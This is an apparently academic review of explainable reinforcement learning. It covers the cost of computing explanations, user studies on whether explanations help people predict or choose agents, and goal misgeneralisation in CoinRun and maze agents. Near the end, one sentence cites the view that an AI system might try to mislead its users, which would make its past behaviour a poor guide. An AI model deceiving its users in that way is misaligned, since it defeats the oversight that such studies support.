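Proactive explanations usually take longer to compute because they need predictions. Comparing the robot's two corridors by simulating 100 trips of 50 steps through each requires the policy to choose 10,000 actions. If each choice takes a millisecond, this takes 10 seconds, plus the time to run the simulator.

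### What an explanation costs to compute

Many methods for explaining a single decision run the policy repeatedly on altered inputs, so the number of runs largely determines how long they take. The following examples use invented numbers and assume that the computer does one run at a time, each taking one millisecond.

Suppose an agent plays a video game from images of 84 by 84 pixels and chooses an action 15 times a second. Blurring the image at every fourth pixel in each direction gives 21 × 21 = 441 altered images. At about a millisecond per image, a saliency map takes 0.44 seconds. The agent acts every 0.067 seconds, so it would take six more actions before the map was ready. A grid of 8 by 8 points, about 11 pixels apart, would let the program finish in time, but the map might miss something as small as a ball. Hardware that processes many images at once would reduce the delay without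 making the map coarser.

Exact Shapley values take far longer to compute. With a single baseline state, 20 features require evaluating 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, sets, which takes about 17 minutes. With 30 features, it takes more than 12 days. If the program averages over 100 states for each set, even the 20-feature calculation takes 29 hours, which an accident investigator could wait for but an operator could not.

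Sampling takes less time. The program adds the features in a few hundred random orders, instead of evaluating every set, and averages each feature's effect. With 200 orders of 20 features, this takes about 4,000 runs, or 4 seconds. The result is an estimate, and halving its typical error takes four times as many orders. The error matters most when two features have similar effects, because another sample could reverse their ranking.

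A program can also generate explanations in advance. The delivery robot has only four states, so its developers could store one explanation for each and display it immediately. Agents that act on camera images rarely see exactly the same image twice, so a stored explanation would have to cover similar states too. But similar states can differ in ways that matter. When the robot's battery is low, for example, its choice is closer if a person is present. Stored explanations also become outdated when developers retrain the agent.

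Training a model to produce explanations also moves most of the computing to before the decision. Beechey and Şimşek's networks estimate Shapley values this way, but may add errors of their own. PolicyExplainer, the interface described in *Why?*, fits a decision tree to the policy before anyone asks a question, so it only has to follow one path through the tree to answer "why this action?" In the examples tested, the trees matched the policy in at least 99% of states.

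Finally, a program can limit its explanations to selected moments. Computing saliency maps for all 900 actions in one minute of the video game would take more than 6 minutes, while maps for the ten most important moments would take 4.4 seconds. PolicyExplainer makes a similar selection for an agent that recommends HIV drugs. The patient's condition can vary continuously, so the interface shows only the 568 most important states that the agent encountered. Such a selection may leave out the case someone needs, as the HIGHLIGHTS summary left out the robot's closest decision about a person.

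### How long people take

An explanation that a computer produces quickly can still take people a minute to understand. *Why?* reports a study in which ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning read explanations of a simulated taxi. PolicyExplainer presented the explanations as diagrams, and another interface listed all the relevant conditions in text. The students used both interfaces and said when they thought they had understood.

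| Question | Diagram, average seconds | Text, average seconds for completed trials |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | 39.7 | 97.8 |
| Why not another action? | 58.5 | 86.9 |
| When does the agent take this action? | 56.2 | 55.8 |

The averages for text leave out several trials in which students gave up because the explanations were too long and hard to follow. These explanations were probably among the hardest, so the averages likely understate how long text took. The near-tie on the third question is therefore also hard to interpret.

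Even the diagrams were too slow for live supervision. The students needed 39.7 seconds on average to understand one action, and an agent acting 15 times a second would take almost 600 more actions in that time. However, the students had no time limit, and the study did not test whether they had really understood.

Narayanan and colleagues tested understanding by asking people to predict an agent's moves in a maze. They used response time as their main measure because they expected most answers to be correct. Participants saw a decision tree for each policy. A complete tree showed the agent's action in every case. A contrastive tree showed the action only where it differed from a simple rule that participants had memorised, and marked all other cases as following the rule. Small trees had 4 or 5 leaves and large ones had 9 or 10.

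Complete trees were significantly faster than contrastive trees when both were large or when only the complete tree was small. When both were small, complete trees were also faster, but the difference fell just short of significance. When only the contrastive tree was small, speed did not clearly differ, although the contrastive tree had about half as many endings as the complete one. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% and did not differ significantly between the two kinds of tree.

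This casts doubt on the idea of teaching operators the agent's usual behaviour in advance and then showing them only the exceptions. Halfway through, 98% of participants correctly answered a question about the memorised rule, so forgetting was not the problem, but they may have needed time to apply the rule and combine it with the tree. The participants had only just learned the rule, and operators with months of practice might do this faster.

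The results may not apply to everyone. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions, and they generated the policies at random instead of training agents. They also asked participants to put accuracy before speed and set no deadline.

More content does not always take longer to understand. In Singh and colleagues' coffee-making study, the group with extra images took about as long as the other group.

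### Advice under time pressure

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested people under time pressure, though with logic puzzles instead of a trained agent. Participants used a set of rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. Some also received an AI recommendation with a one-line reason. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. In the timed condition, a clock counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, but people could still answer after it reached zero.

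The first of two experiments had 159 participants, and the table gives its results under time pressure. An inferior medicine counts as half right in the accuracy score, so the AI alone would score 0.70. Over-reliance is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations for which participants gave the same answer as the AI.

| Advice | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
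| None | 0.59 | 41 | – |
| Before the person answers | 0.72 | 39 | 0.56 |
| After the person's first answer | 0.75 | 56 | 0.42 |

In the second experiment, each of the 316 participants worked either with or without a timer throughout. When advice was shown first, participants with the timer over-relied on it significantly more often than those without (p = 0.008). Timed participants were also faster when advice came first than when it came after their own answer, but they over-relied on it more often. Accuracy was similar either way. The first experiment found no significant effect of time pressure on over-reliance (p = 0.13), perhaps because its participants switched between timed and untimed blocks and kept working quickly once they had seen the timer.

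However, Swaroop and colleagues cite an earlier study in which time pressure sometimes increased and sometimes reduced reliance on AI, depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

Medical research has raised the same trade-off between accuracy and time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment on emergency care for injured patients, in which 35 medical providers from six health systems took part. It compared two displays, one that only gathered information and one that also recommended treatments. Providers were sharply divided over the recommendations. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who made diagnoses with AI support took longer when the stakes were higher, but the experiment did not vary how much time they had.

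### Can a short explanation be worse than none?

In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, people who received the AI's advice scored higher on average than people who didn't, even though they relied on it too much. But the AI alone also scored higher than people working alone, so following its advice was often a good strategy. Every recommendation came with a reason, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the recommendation.

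An operator supervising an agent already sees what it chooses, so the part of an explanation that matters to them is the reason for the choice. A short explanation may stop the operator from interfering with good choices, but it may also make bad choices look sensible. Which effect matters more depends on how often each occurs and how much good or harm it does.

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips and chooses the wrong corridor on 50 of them. These numbers are invented.

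| Operator sees | Needless stops in 950 good trips | Wrong choices stopped out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the robot's choice | 95 | 30 |
| The choice and a short explanation | 19 | 15 |

With the explanation, the operator makes 76 fewer needless stops but misses 15 more wrong choices. The explanation does more harm than good if missing a wrong choice is more than about five times as bad as a needless stop (76 ÷ 15 ≈ 5.1). If a needless stop delays a delivery by a minute and a wrong choice can injure someone, the operator would be better off without the explanation. It would probably be worth having for a robot that carries laundry through empty basements.

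A designer can sometimes avoid this choice by extending the deadline. The robot could wait at the junction whenever it estimates similar returns for the two corridors, which would give the operator time to look at the camera. This would slow some deliveries, but it would let the operator check the close decision in which a person is present and the battery is low. The robot would not wait if it wrongly estimated a much higher return for one corridor, so the operator would not get extra time to catch that error.

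## Testing whether people understand the agent

Researchers measure people's understanding of an agent in different ways. One is to see whether an operator stops a robot on bad trips and leaves it alone on good ones, since an operator who does this probably understands something about it. Other researchers ask people to predict what the agent will do, or ask whether an explanation satisfied them. An explanation method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

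### Seven things an explanation might improve

| Outcome | Definition | Test with the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | The person rates the explanation as clear, useful or sufficient | "Did this help you?" |
| Trust | The person says they are willing to depend on the agent | "How much do you trust the robot, from 1 to 5?" |
| Fitting reliance | The person depends on the agent where it is good enough, and not elsewhere | Does the operator stop it only on bad trips? |
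| Predicting the next action | The person names the action the agent will take in a given state | Which corridor will it take now? |
| Identifying the goal | The person names the reward the agent learned to maximise | Is it trying to save energy or to deliver quickly? |
| Choosing the better agent | The person picks the agent that performs better | Which of two robots should the hospital buy? |
| Working better together | The person and the agent achieve more, or need less time | Do more medicines arrive on time? |

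Satisfaction and trust are opinions, so nobody can mark them right or wrong. For the other five, researchers compare what people say or do with a fact about the agent or the task.

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) defines appropriate trust as trust that matches what a system can do, so a higher trust rating is an improvement only if the agent's abilities justify it. *ReShap* (2026) describes a "trust calibration task" in which people watch clips of agents and rate how much they trust each agent's decisions. To measure calibration, researchers would also have to compare those ratings with the quality of the decisions.

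A person can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another because they require different knowledge. A nurse may correctly predict that the robot will take the long corridor when someone is present, without knowing whether it is avoiding a collision or following a hospital rule. A buyer may see that one robot bumps into people less often than another but be unable to predict either robot's route. Someone who predicts the robot perfectly may still work badly with it if reading the explanations distracts them.

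In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave an agent feedback and then received one of three kinds of explanation. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. One group agreed more strongly than the others that the explanations had shown how their feedback changed the agent, but another group was better at judging whether the agent had improved. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), by contrast, a new kind of explanation improved people's predictions about a team of agents and also received higher ratings.

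### Correct predictions without an explanation

Suppose researchers test people on trips from the robot's log. Because people are rarely in the corridor, a visitor who always answers "short corridor" is right 96% of the time, and one who assumes that any sensible robot avoids people is right every time. Neither has read an explanation. To measure what an explanation contributes, researchers need a comparison:

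gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) therefore recommends that every study include a condition without an explanation. The choice of test states also matters. If the test includes the poster that the robot mistakes for a person, the visitor who expects sensible behaviour will predict wrongly, and an explanation that mentions the robot's mistake can improve the prediction.

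An explanation can also reveal the answer to a test question. For example, "It took the long corridor because someone was there" states what the agent did, so asking people what it did on that trip tests only whether they can read the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers point out that this limits which explanations researchers can evaluate fairly with such a test. Researchers can reduce the problem by testing people on new situations, as Madumal and colleagues did in *StarCraft II*.

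### How close a test comes to real work

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded:** people who would use the explanation do their real task with it, as when hospital staff supervise the robot during a shift.
- **Human-grounded:** people, often without expertise, do a simplified task, such as predicting the robot's route from a picture.
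- **Functionally grounded:** no people take part, and researchers calculate a score such as a surrogate's fidelity or the number of nodes in a tree. The automated tests of saliency maps belong here.

Tests with real users and real tasks provide the most relevant evidence but cost the most. Milani and colleagues surveyed 74 papers on explaining agents and found that only 16 included a user study. *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* (Moll and Dorsch, 2025) covers work from 2017 to 2025 and reports that researchers rarely measure whether explanations improve people's decisions.

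Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure an explanation's "actionability", its ability to change what people do. They propose four tasks for developers looking for faults. The first is to predict the agent's next action. Answers are easy to score, but an agent may take thousands of actions, and knowing one reveals little about its overall plan. The second is to identify the agent's goal, which covers the whole plan but requires researchers to train several agents with different rewards. The third is to predict a subgoal, such as reaching the charger. A subgoal covers more than one action but less than the whole plan, and there is no agreed way to determine an agent's true subgoal. The fourth is to say what would have to change in a situation for the agent to act differently. These answers are easy to check, but finding the smallest change takes a lot of computing.

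Gyevnar and Towers propose that when people work alongside an agent, researchers measure the team's score and how often its members get in each other's way. A good score doesn't prove that the explanation helped, since a team can succeed without one. They suggest recording response times for both kinds of use, but warn that the times vary a lot for other reasons.

### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

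In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 78% of the participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers built a simple game in which the agent had to choose one of four quarters of a map to attack at each of 14 decision points. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damage to itself or its friends.

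All participants saw the agent's actions and score. Some also saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing the value of each type of reward, some saw both, and some saw neither. At each decision point, participants predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent worked. The researchers marked these descriptions for four basic concepts, worth 25% each, with small additions and deductions for details.

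People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers combined the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than those who hadn't (p = 0.012), but the advantage for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

Part of this gain may have been easy to achieve, because one of the four concepts was that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the tutorial introduced the bars as the agent's prediction of its future score. But the bars also revealed something less obvious, since all 8 people who noticed the agent's exaggerated fear of damaging its own side had seen them. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. This is weaker evidence that the maps helped, since about half of all participants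 had seen them.

The effect on predictions depended on the situation.

| Decision point | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of people without explanations were right | The agent's choice was easy to guess |
| 6, 9 and 11 | People with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best | Too much information |
| 10 and 12 | No group did better than 25%, the rate expected from guessing | The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies |
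| 4 | 77% of people were wrong | The agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend |

The results differed across the 14 points in ways that an average would have hidden. At point 10, everyone who saw only the reward bars predicted wrongly. The decision depended on the agent's own health, which the saliency maps could have helped them notice. At point 4, 68% of the people who predicted correctly had seen the bars. At points 6, 9 and 11, the group that gave the best descriptions made the worst predictions. Some of its members tried to consider everything they had seen, while people without explanations used simple rules such as "it attacks the enemy with the lowest health".

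No group's predictions improved noticeably during the session. Anderson and colleagues suggest that 14 decisions may have been too few, and the time limits may also have affected how well people understood the agent. They simplified the game to keep conditions equal, so the results may not apply to a full strategy game.

### Selected clips with and without saliency maps

Huber and colleagues tested whether policy summaries and saliency maps work better together. They recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and showed them three agents playing *Pac-Man*. One had learned from the game's usual score, one earned rewards only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

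Each agent's summary showed five moments from its games. Half the participants saw randomly chosen moments, and half saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Half of each group also saw saliency maps laid over the clips. Because the agents had nine actions, the researchers measured a moment's importance by the gap between the best and second-best Q-values instead of between the best and worst.

Participants selected up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in their own words. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, with a bonus for each correct answer. The researchers hid the on-screen score so that people had to judge the agents by how they played.

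| What people saw | Score for picking objects | Correct choice of agent | Satisfaction after the strategy task, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random moments with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Selected moments | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Selected moments with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Showing people selected moments instead of random clips significantly improved their choice of objects, with or without the maps. It also significantly improved their choice of agent when there were no maps. People who saw only random clips did hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

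Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to any of these results, though the maps may have helped people choose between agents from random clips (p = 0.062) and describe strategies from selected clips (p = 0.088). Most participants did not mention the maps when giving reasons for their answers. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread over the screen, when it had not yet learned what was important.

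The test of strategy may also have put the saliency maps at a disadvantage. Nobody knows an agent's true reasoning, so the researchers based the correct answers on the rewards they had given each agent. But an agent rewarded for eating power pills does not necessarily look directly at them, so a map can be faithful to the network and still lead people to an answer the researchers marked wrong. The study also used only one game, one way of selecting clips and one kind of saliency map.

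### Can people tell what an agent is trying to do?

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man* with different goals. One earned rewards for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every step it survived, so its goal was to die quickly.

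The researchers recruited 100 people online, all native English speakers in North America or the UK. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. For each question, they saw a moment from the game with an explanation, chose which goal the agent was pursuing, and rated their confidence. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | How well people felt they understood, out of 5 |
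|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 271 of 400 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Text and graph of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 180 of 400 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 220 of 400 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 188 of 400 | 24% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the agent almost as well from a sentence naming its next action as from a video, but they answered nearly twice as many questions correctly with the video. Across all four methods, people were confident or very confident in 859 answers, and about 533 of these (62%) were wrong. With the video, accuracy generally rose with confidence, apart from a few answers at the lowest level. With the sentence, people who were very confident did worse than those who were merely confident. Towers and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot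 rely on people's own ratings to judge whether an explanation works. They add that two earlier studies also found high confidence alongside poor performance.

Behind these averages, accuracy also varied by goal. People identified the agent whose goal was to die 50.5% of the time from its expected rewards, but did little better than guessing for the other three. Only that agent's expected rewards were negative, so people could identify it by the minus sign. The sentence worked best for the agent whose goal was to survive, with 46.5% correct. But people often chose survival whatever the true goal was, perhaps because it seemed a natural one. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. In chess, by contrast, SARFA's maps matched strong players' judgements.

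SARFA explains the choice of the next action, so it was not designed for a test about long-term goals. The study also had no group without an explanation. The sentence naming the next action comes close, and Gyevnar and Towers suggest using such a sentence as a baseline. An ordinary clip of the agent playing would have been a useful comparison for the video, because people might have recognised the goal just as easily from the clip. Several participants said that the task or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the introduction.

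### Which explanations helped with which tasks

Saliency maps alone did not clearly help in any of the three experiments. People still have to work out why the highlighted region matters and what the agent will do about it. Moll and Dorsch call this a "supportive" strategy, as opposed to a "constructive" one that states the explanation outright. But this distinction doesn't explain all the results, because people also had to draw their own conclusions from the video, which worked best.

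A better predictor of success may be whether an explanation shows what people are being asked about. Reward bars, which show what an agent values, helped people describe how it makes decisions. Clips of important moments, which show what an agent does when the stakes are high, helped people choose between agents. A video of what happens next helped people identify a goal. The results for causal chains in *StarCraft II* also fit this pattern. However, the pattern comes from comparing different studies, and nobody has tested all these methods on all these tasks.

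Reward bars may also suit the way people already think. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) found that people learning a robot's policy mostly explained its behaviour in terms of the costs and trade-offs in its environment.

Olson and colleagues ran an experiment with a *Space Invaders* agent that could not see the position of its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified this flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw images of counterfactual states, according to *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026).

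### From games to experts at work

The participants in the three main experiments were mostly laypeople who spent between 15 minutes and two hours with an unfamiliar agent. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that the main users of explanations in deployed AI systems were engineers debugging a model. Engineers know more about networks and can spend days on a problem, so results from laypeople may underestimate how useful a technical explanation is to them. There is slight evidence of this in Huber and colleagues' data, where participants who had studied or researched AI chose the better agent more often with saliency maps than without, but each group had only four or five such participants.

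Expertise can also make explanations less useful. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) describes a study by Paleja and colleagues in which people played *Minecraft* with an agent that followed a hand-written policy. Beginners did better when the agent reported what it was doing, but not when they saw its full decision tree. Experienced players did worse with explanations, perhaps because they found them distracting. Participants gave higher ratings to agents that explained themselves, whether or not the explanations improved their play.

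Fernandes and Sardinha tried something similar with a trained agent, having 38 people cook with it in the kitchen game *Overcooked-AI*. Some received text or spoken messages about the agent's current subtask, such as fetching an onion, while others received none. The messages had no significant effect on performance, but with so few people the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Spoken messages significantly weakened people's sense of partnership with the agent. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that speech led people to expect a partner who could plan ahead, which this agent could not do.

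Testing is also easier for researchers in games than it would be in a hospital. In Pac-Man, the better agent is the one with the higher score, and the researchers know each agent's goal because they chose its reward. With the delivery robot, staff might disagree about how many late medicines they would accept to avoid one collision, so they would first have to agree on what counts as a good trip.

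Rachum and colleagues propose a test closer to an engineer's work. They plan to give a developer a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, then measure how well the agent performs after the developer tries to repair it. In one case, the discount rate is 0.3 instead of 0.99, so the agent settles for small treasures nearby. A developer with no explanation method provides the baseline. To limit costs, they will use a language model that writes code as the developer, and they acknowledge that its results may not apply to people. They have published the design but no results. Having human engineers attempt the same repairs would show whether the methods that help the language model also help them.

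## Functional and mechanistic understanding

Repairing an agent usually requires more knowledge of it than predicting its behavior does. To predict a delivery robot's route, a nurse may only need to know that it takes the long corridor when a person is present. An engineer who wants to stop the robot from avoiding posters of people would also want to know which part of its network reacts to the posters.

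In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) distinguish a functional understanding of a model's black-box behaviour from a mechanistic or algorithmic understanding of its inner workings, and seek only the former.

Functional and mechanistic understanding differ in what people learn, not in what access a method needs. Relevance propagation, one of the methods in the tutorial, starts from a network's output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until each input pixel has a share. The method needs access to every layer, but someone who studies the resulting picture learns which pixels contributed to the output and almost nothing about what the layers in between do.

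### Two meanings of "functional"

In psychology and philosophy, "functional" often refers to purpose. Tania Lombrozo and Daniel Wilkenfeld use it for explanations that cite what something is for, and contrast these with explanations that cite parts and processes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls explanations by purpose "telic" and gives the example that the heart exists to pump blood.

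| Statement about the delivery robot | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|
| It takes the long corridor whenever a person is present | Functional, in the sense of behaviour |
| It takes the long corridor in order to avoid collisions | Functional, in the sense of purpose |
| One part of its network responds to human outlines and raises the score of the long corridor | Mechanistic |

A description of an agent's behaviour can be right even when the purpose attributed to the agent is wrong. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. Each chest took one key to open, and the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest,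 although half were useless. Because keys were scarce in training, an observer would naturally have thought that the agent collected them in order to open chests, but "it collects every key it can" would have been a better guide to its behaviour in the new mazes. In what follows, "functional" refers only to behaviour.

### Levels of explanation

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) sorts questions about AI systems using a scheme David Marr devised for studying minds and brains.

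| Marr's level | Question | Possible answer for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it do, and why does that suit its surroundings? | It takes the long corridor when a person is present, because collisions are likelier in the short one |
| Algorithmic | How does it get from input to output? | It estimates both returns and picks the higher |
| Implementational | Where does this happen physically? | On a chip in the robot's base |

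Zednik says that people answer "what" and "why" questions about a system by examining its environment, and "how" and "where" questions by examining its internals. Functional understanding therefore belongs to the computational level, and mechanistic understanding mainly to the algorithmic level.

Zednik's example of a "how" question comes from a 2018 study by Hupkes and colleagues, in which networks calculated sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could finish each bracket before using its result, or remove the brackets and keep a running total from left to right. Both strategies give the answer −1, but just after the 3, a network using the first would hold an intermediate result of −1, while one using the second would hold a running total of 6. The researchers trained another network to read such values from the original network's internal activity, and the readings fitted the running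 total better.

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) argues that someone can understand a system without complete or strictly true information about it. Like Oh, he cites simplified scientific models, which the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods". Páez still thinks that functional understanding falls short of what explainable AI is meant to achieve, and he recommends simpler models that approximate the network.

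He also writes that nobody can trace a deep network's successes and failures to particular causal paths in its hidden layers, and mentions the randomness that enters during training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree. They treat a trained network as a deterministic function, so researchers can repeat any calculation exactly and change any step in it. Randomness in training makes it hard to predict which network will result, but it doesn't prevent researchers from tracing that network once it is trained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also assume that people could understand what they traced, but they call this a conjecture.

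### A lookup table and a planner

The earlier robot, which we can call the planner, compares the returns of both corridors on every trip. A second robot looks up its action in a stored list with one entry for each of the four states. The two robots choose the same action in every state, so they share every functional description. No test of their choices could tell them apart, although timing their decisions might if the planner takes longer.

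Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The explanation "It compares the two returns and takes the higher" is behaviourally faithful to both robots but explanatorily faithful only to the planner.

This difference matters to an engineer who wants to change the robot, but not to the nurse. Suppose the hospital widens the short corridor, and the expected collision penalty there falls from 6 to 2 when a person is present. The engineer enters the new number in the planner. With a person present, the short corridor is now worth 7 on a full battery and 5 on a low one, compared with 6 and 2 for the long corridor, so the planner switches to the short corridor in both states. The lookup table has no penalty to edit, so the engineer has to work out the new actions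 and write them in.

The case is artificial because it assumes someone knows what both robots do in every state. Nobody could store or test a separate action for every possible camera image. With real agents, the usual problem is that two descriptions agree in every situation anyone has tried but disagree in others.

### People or vests

Suppose the robot trained on a building site where everyone wore a reflective vest, and it learned to take the long corridor whenever someone was in the short one. It might be avoiding people, vests, only people who wear vests, or anything that is either a person or a vest. All four rules fit every trip in its records.

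| In the short corridor | Avoids people | Avoids vests | Avoids only people in vests | Avoids either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a vest | Long | Long | Long | Long |
| Person without a vest | Long | Short | Short | Long |
| Vest on a coat stand | Short | Long | Short | Long |
| Nothing | Short | Short | Short | Short |

Two simulator trials, one for each of the middle rows, would be enough to distinguish all four rules. But the list of rules may be incomplete. The robot might be reacting to bright colours, to movement or to anything taller than a metre. Each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations to try, and testers won't test a feature they haven't thought of, such as height.

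Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind on an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so the agent's success there could not show which one it followed. They then placed it in a maze with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases in which it had to pass through the line to get there, so it was mostly following colour.

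An engineer could also look inside the delivery robot's network for activity that rises when a vest is in view. In the training images, vests and people always appeared together, so this activity would rise just as reliably for people. The engineer would still need new images that show vests and people separately to tell which one the activity tracks.

Even a clear correlation would not be enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who draw on work by Harding, set three conditions for saying that some activity in a network represents a feature. For the vest, they would be:

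- **Information:** the activity goes together with vests.
- **Use:** if the engineer removes that information, the network does its task worse, for example by sending the robot towards someone in a vest.
- **Misrepresentation:** if the engineer inserts the activity while the corridor is empty, the robot is more likely to act as if a vest were there.

Such an inspection might show that the activity responds to reflective stripes of any kind, which would suggest testing a wheelchair with reflectors, a case nobody had thought to include in the trials. It would also show the engineer what to alter in the network. But even without an inspection, the hospital can find out whether the robot will drive towards a nurse who isn't wearing a vest by running a single trial in the simulator.

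### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its reward specified.

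An agent can collect many coins without seeking them out. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A crude program that just keeps moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, so the agent probably ran into most of its coins on the way. The paper mainly promotes a company's own method, but this comparison does not depend on that method.

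Two explanations, "it moves right" and "it goes to the wall", fitted the agents' behaviour equally well. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

The researchers also examined the critic's estimates of future reward. These were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, peaking when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Someone who took these estimates for the agent's goal would have predicted that it would stop there, but the actor, which chooses the moves, had learned something else. Examining the wrong part of a system can therefore mislead, although the researchers only read the critic's output and did not trace how the actor chose its moves.

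Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also cope with coins elsewhere. A maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in one corner needed more variety. They had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped using location as a guide.

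Even "it pursues the wrong goal" is a functional description. To make it precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two ways of predicting the agent's path τ:

p(τ | agents) > p(τ | devices)

The test compares a path's average probability under policies that pursue various possible goals with its average probability under "devices", simple tables that assign an action to whatever lies directly ahead. If the first is larger and the agent earns little reward, the researchers count the case as goal misgeneralisation. They checked the test on artificial paths in a small grid. It gave a 99.99% probability that a path leading straight to the goal's old position came from an agent rather than a device, and about 7% for a path that mostly wandered at random.

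This does not show whether the agent plans. A larger table, with an action for every square of the grid, could lead the agent to the old position by the same route. A goal can therefore be the best description of what an agent does even if nothing inside the agent compares possible futures.

### Does mechanistic understanding carry further?

The argument for mechanistic understanding is that it supports predictions beyond the situations in which an agent has been tested, while functional understanding does not. People can test an agent in only a tiny share of the situations it might meet, and several descriptions of its behavior will usually fit the results but imply different behavior in untested situations. The same network acts in all of these situations, so someone who knew how it turned images into actions could work out what it would do in new ones.

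Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that because there are too many possible inputs to list, an explanation of behaviour must either leave some out or lump different ones together. They consider such explanations unlikely to suffice in unfamiliar conditions and advise against relying on them when the stakes are high. They add that an AI system might be trying to mislead its users, which would make its past behaviour a poor guide to its future behaviour.

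CoinRun supports the first half of the argument. "It goes to the coin" accurately described the agent's behavior in thousands of training levels, but failed as soon as the coin moved. The experiments do not support the second half, because the researchers discovered the failure by moving the coin, not by studying the network. Functional descriptions can also hold outside the range in which people tested them. If the robot really does avoid people, that description will also be true in a new building, although the owner has less reason to rely on it there.

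**A mechanistic explanation short enough to be useful may mislead.** The full record of a network's calculations predicts its action for any input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is neither concise nor illuminating. Using it to predict an action requires running all the calculations, which amounts to querying the agent. Any shorter account leaves things out, so anyone writing a mechanistic explanation faces the same choice between omitting cases and lumping them together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness relative to a dataset, so an account could match the network's inner steps on the images researchers used but not on others.

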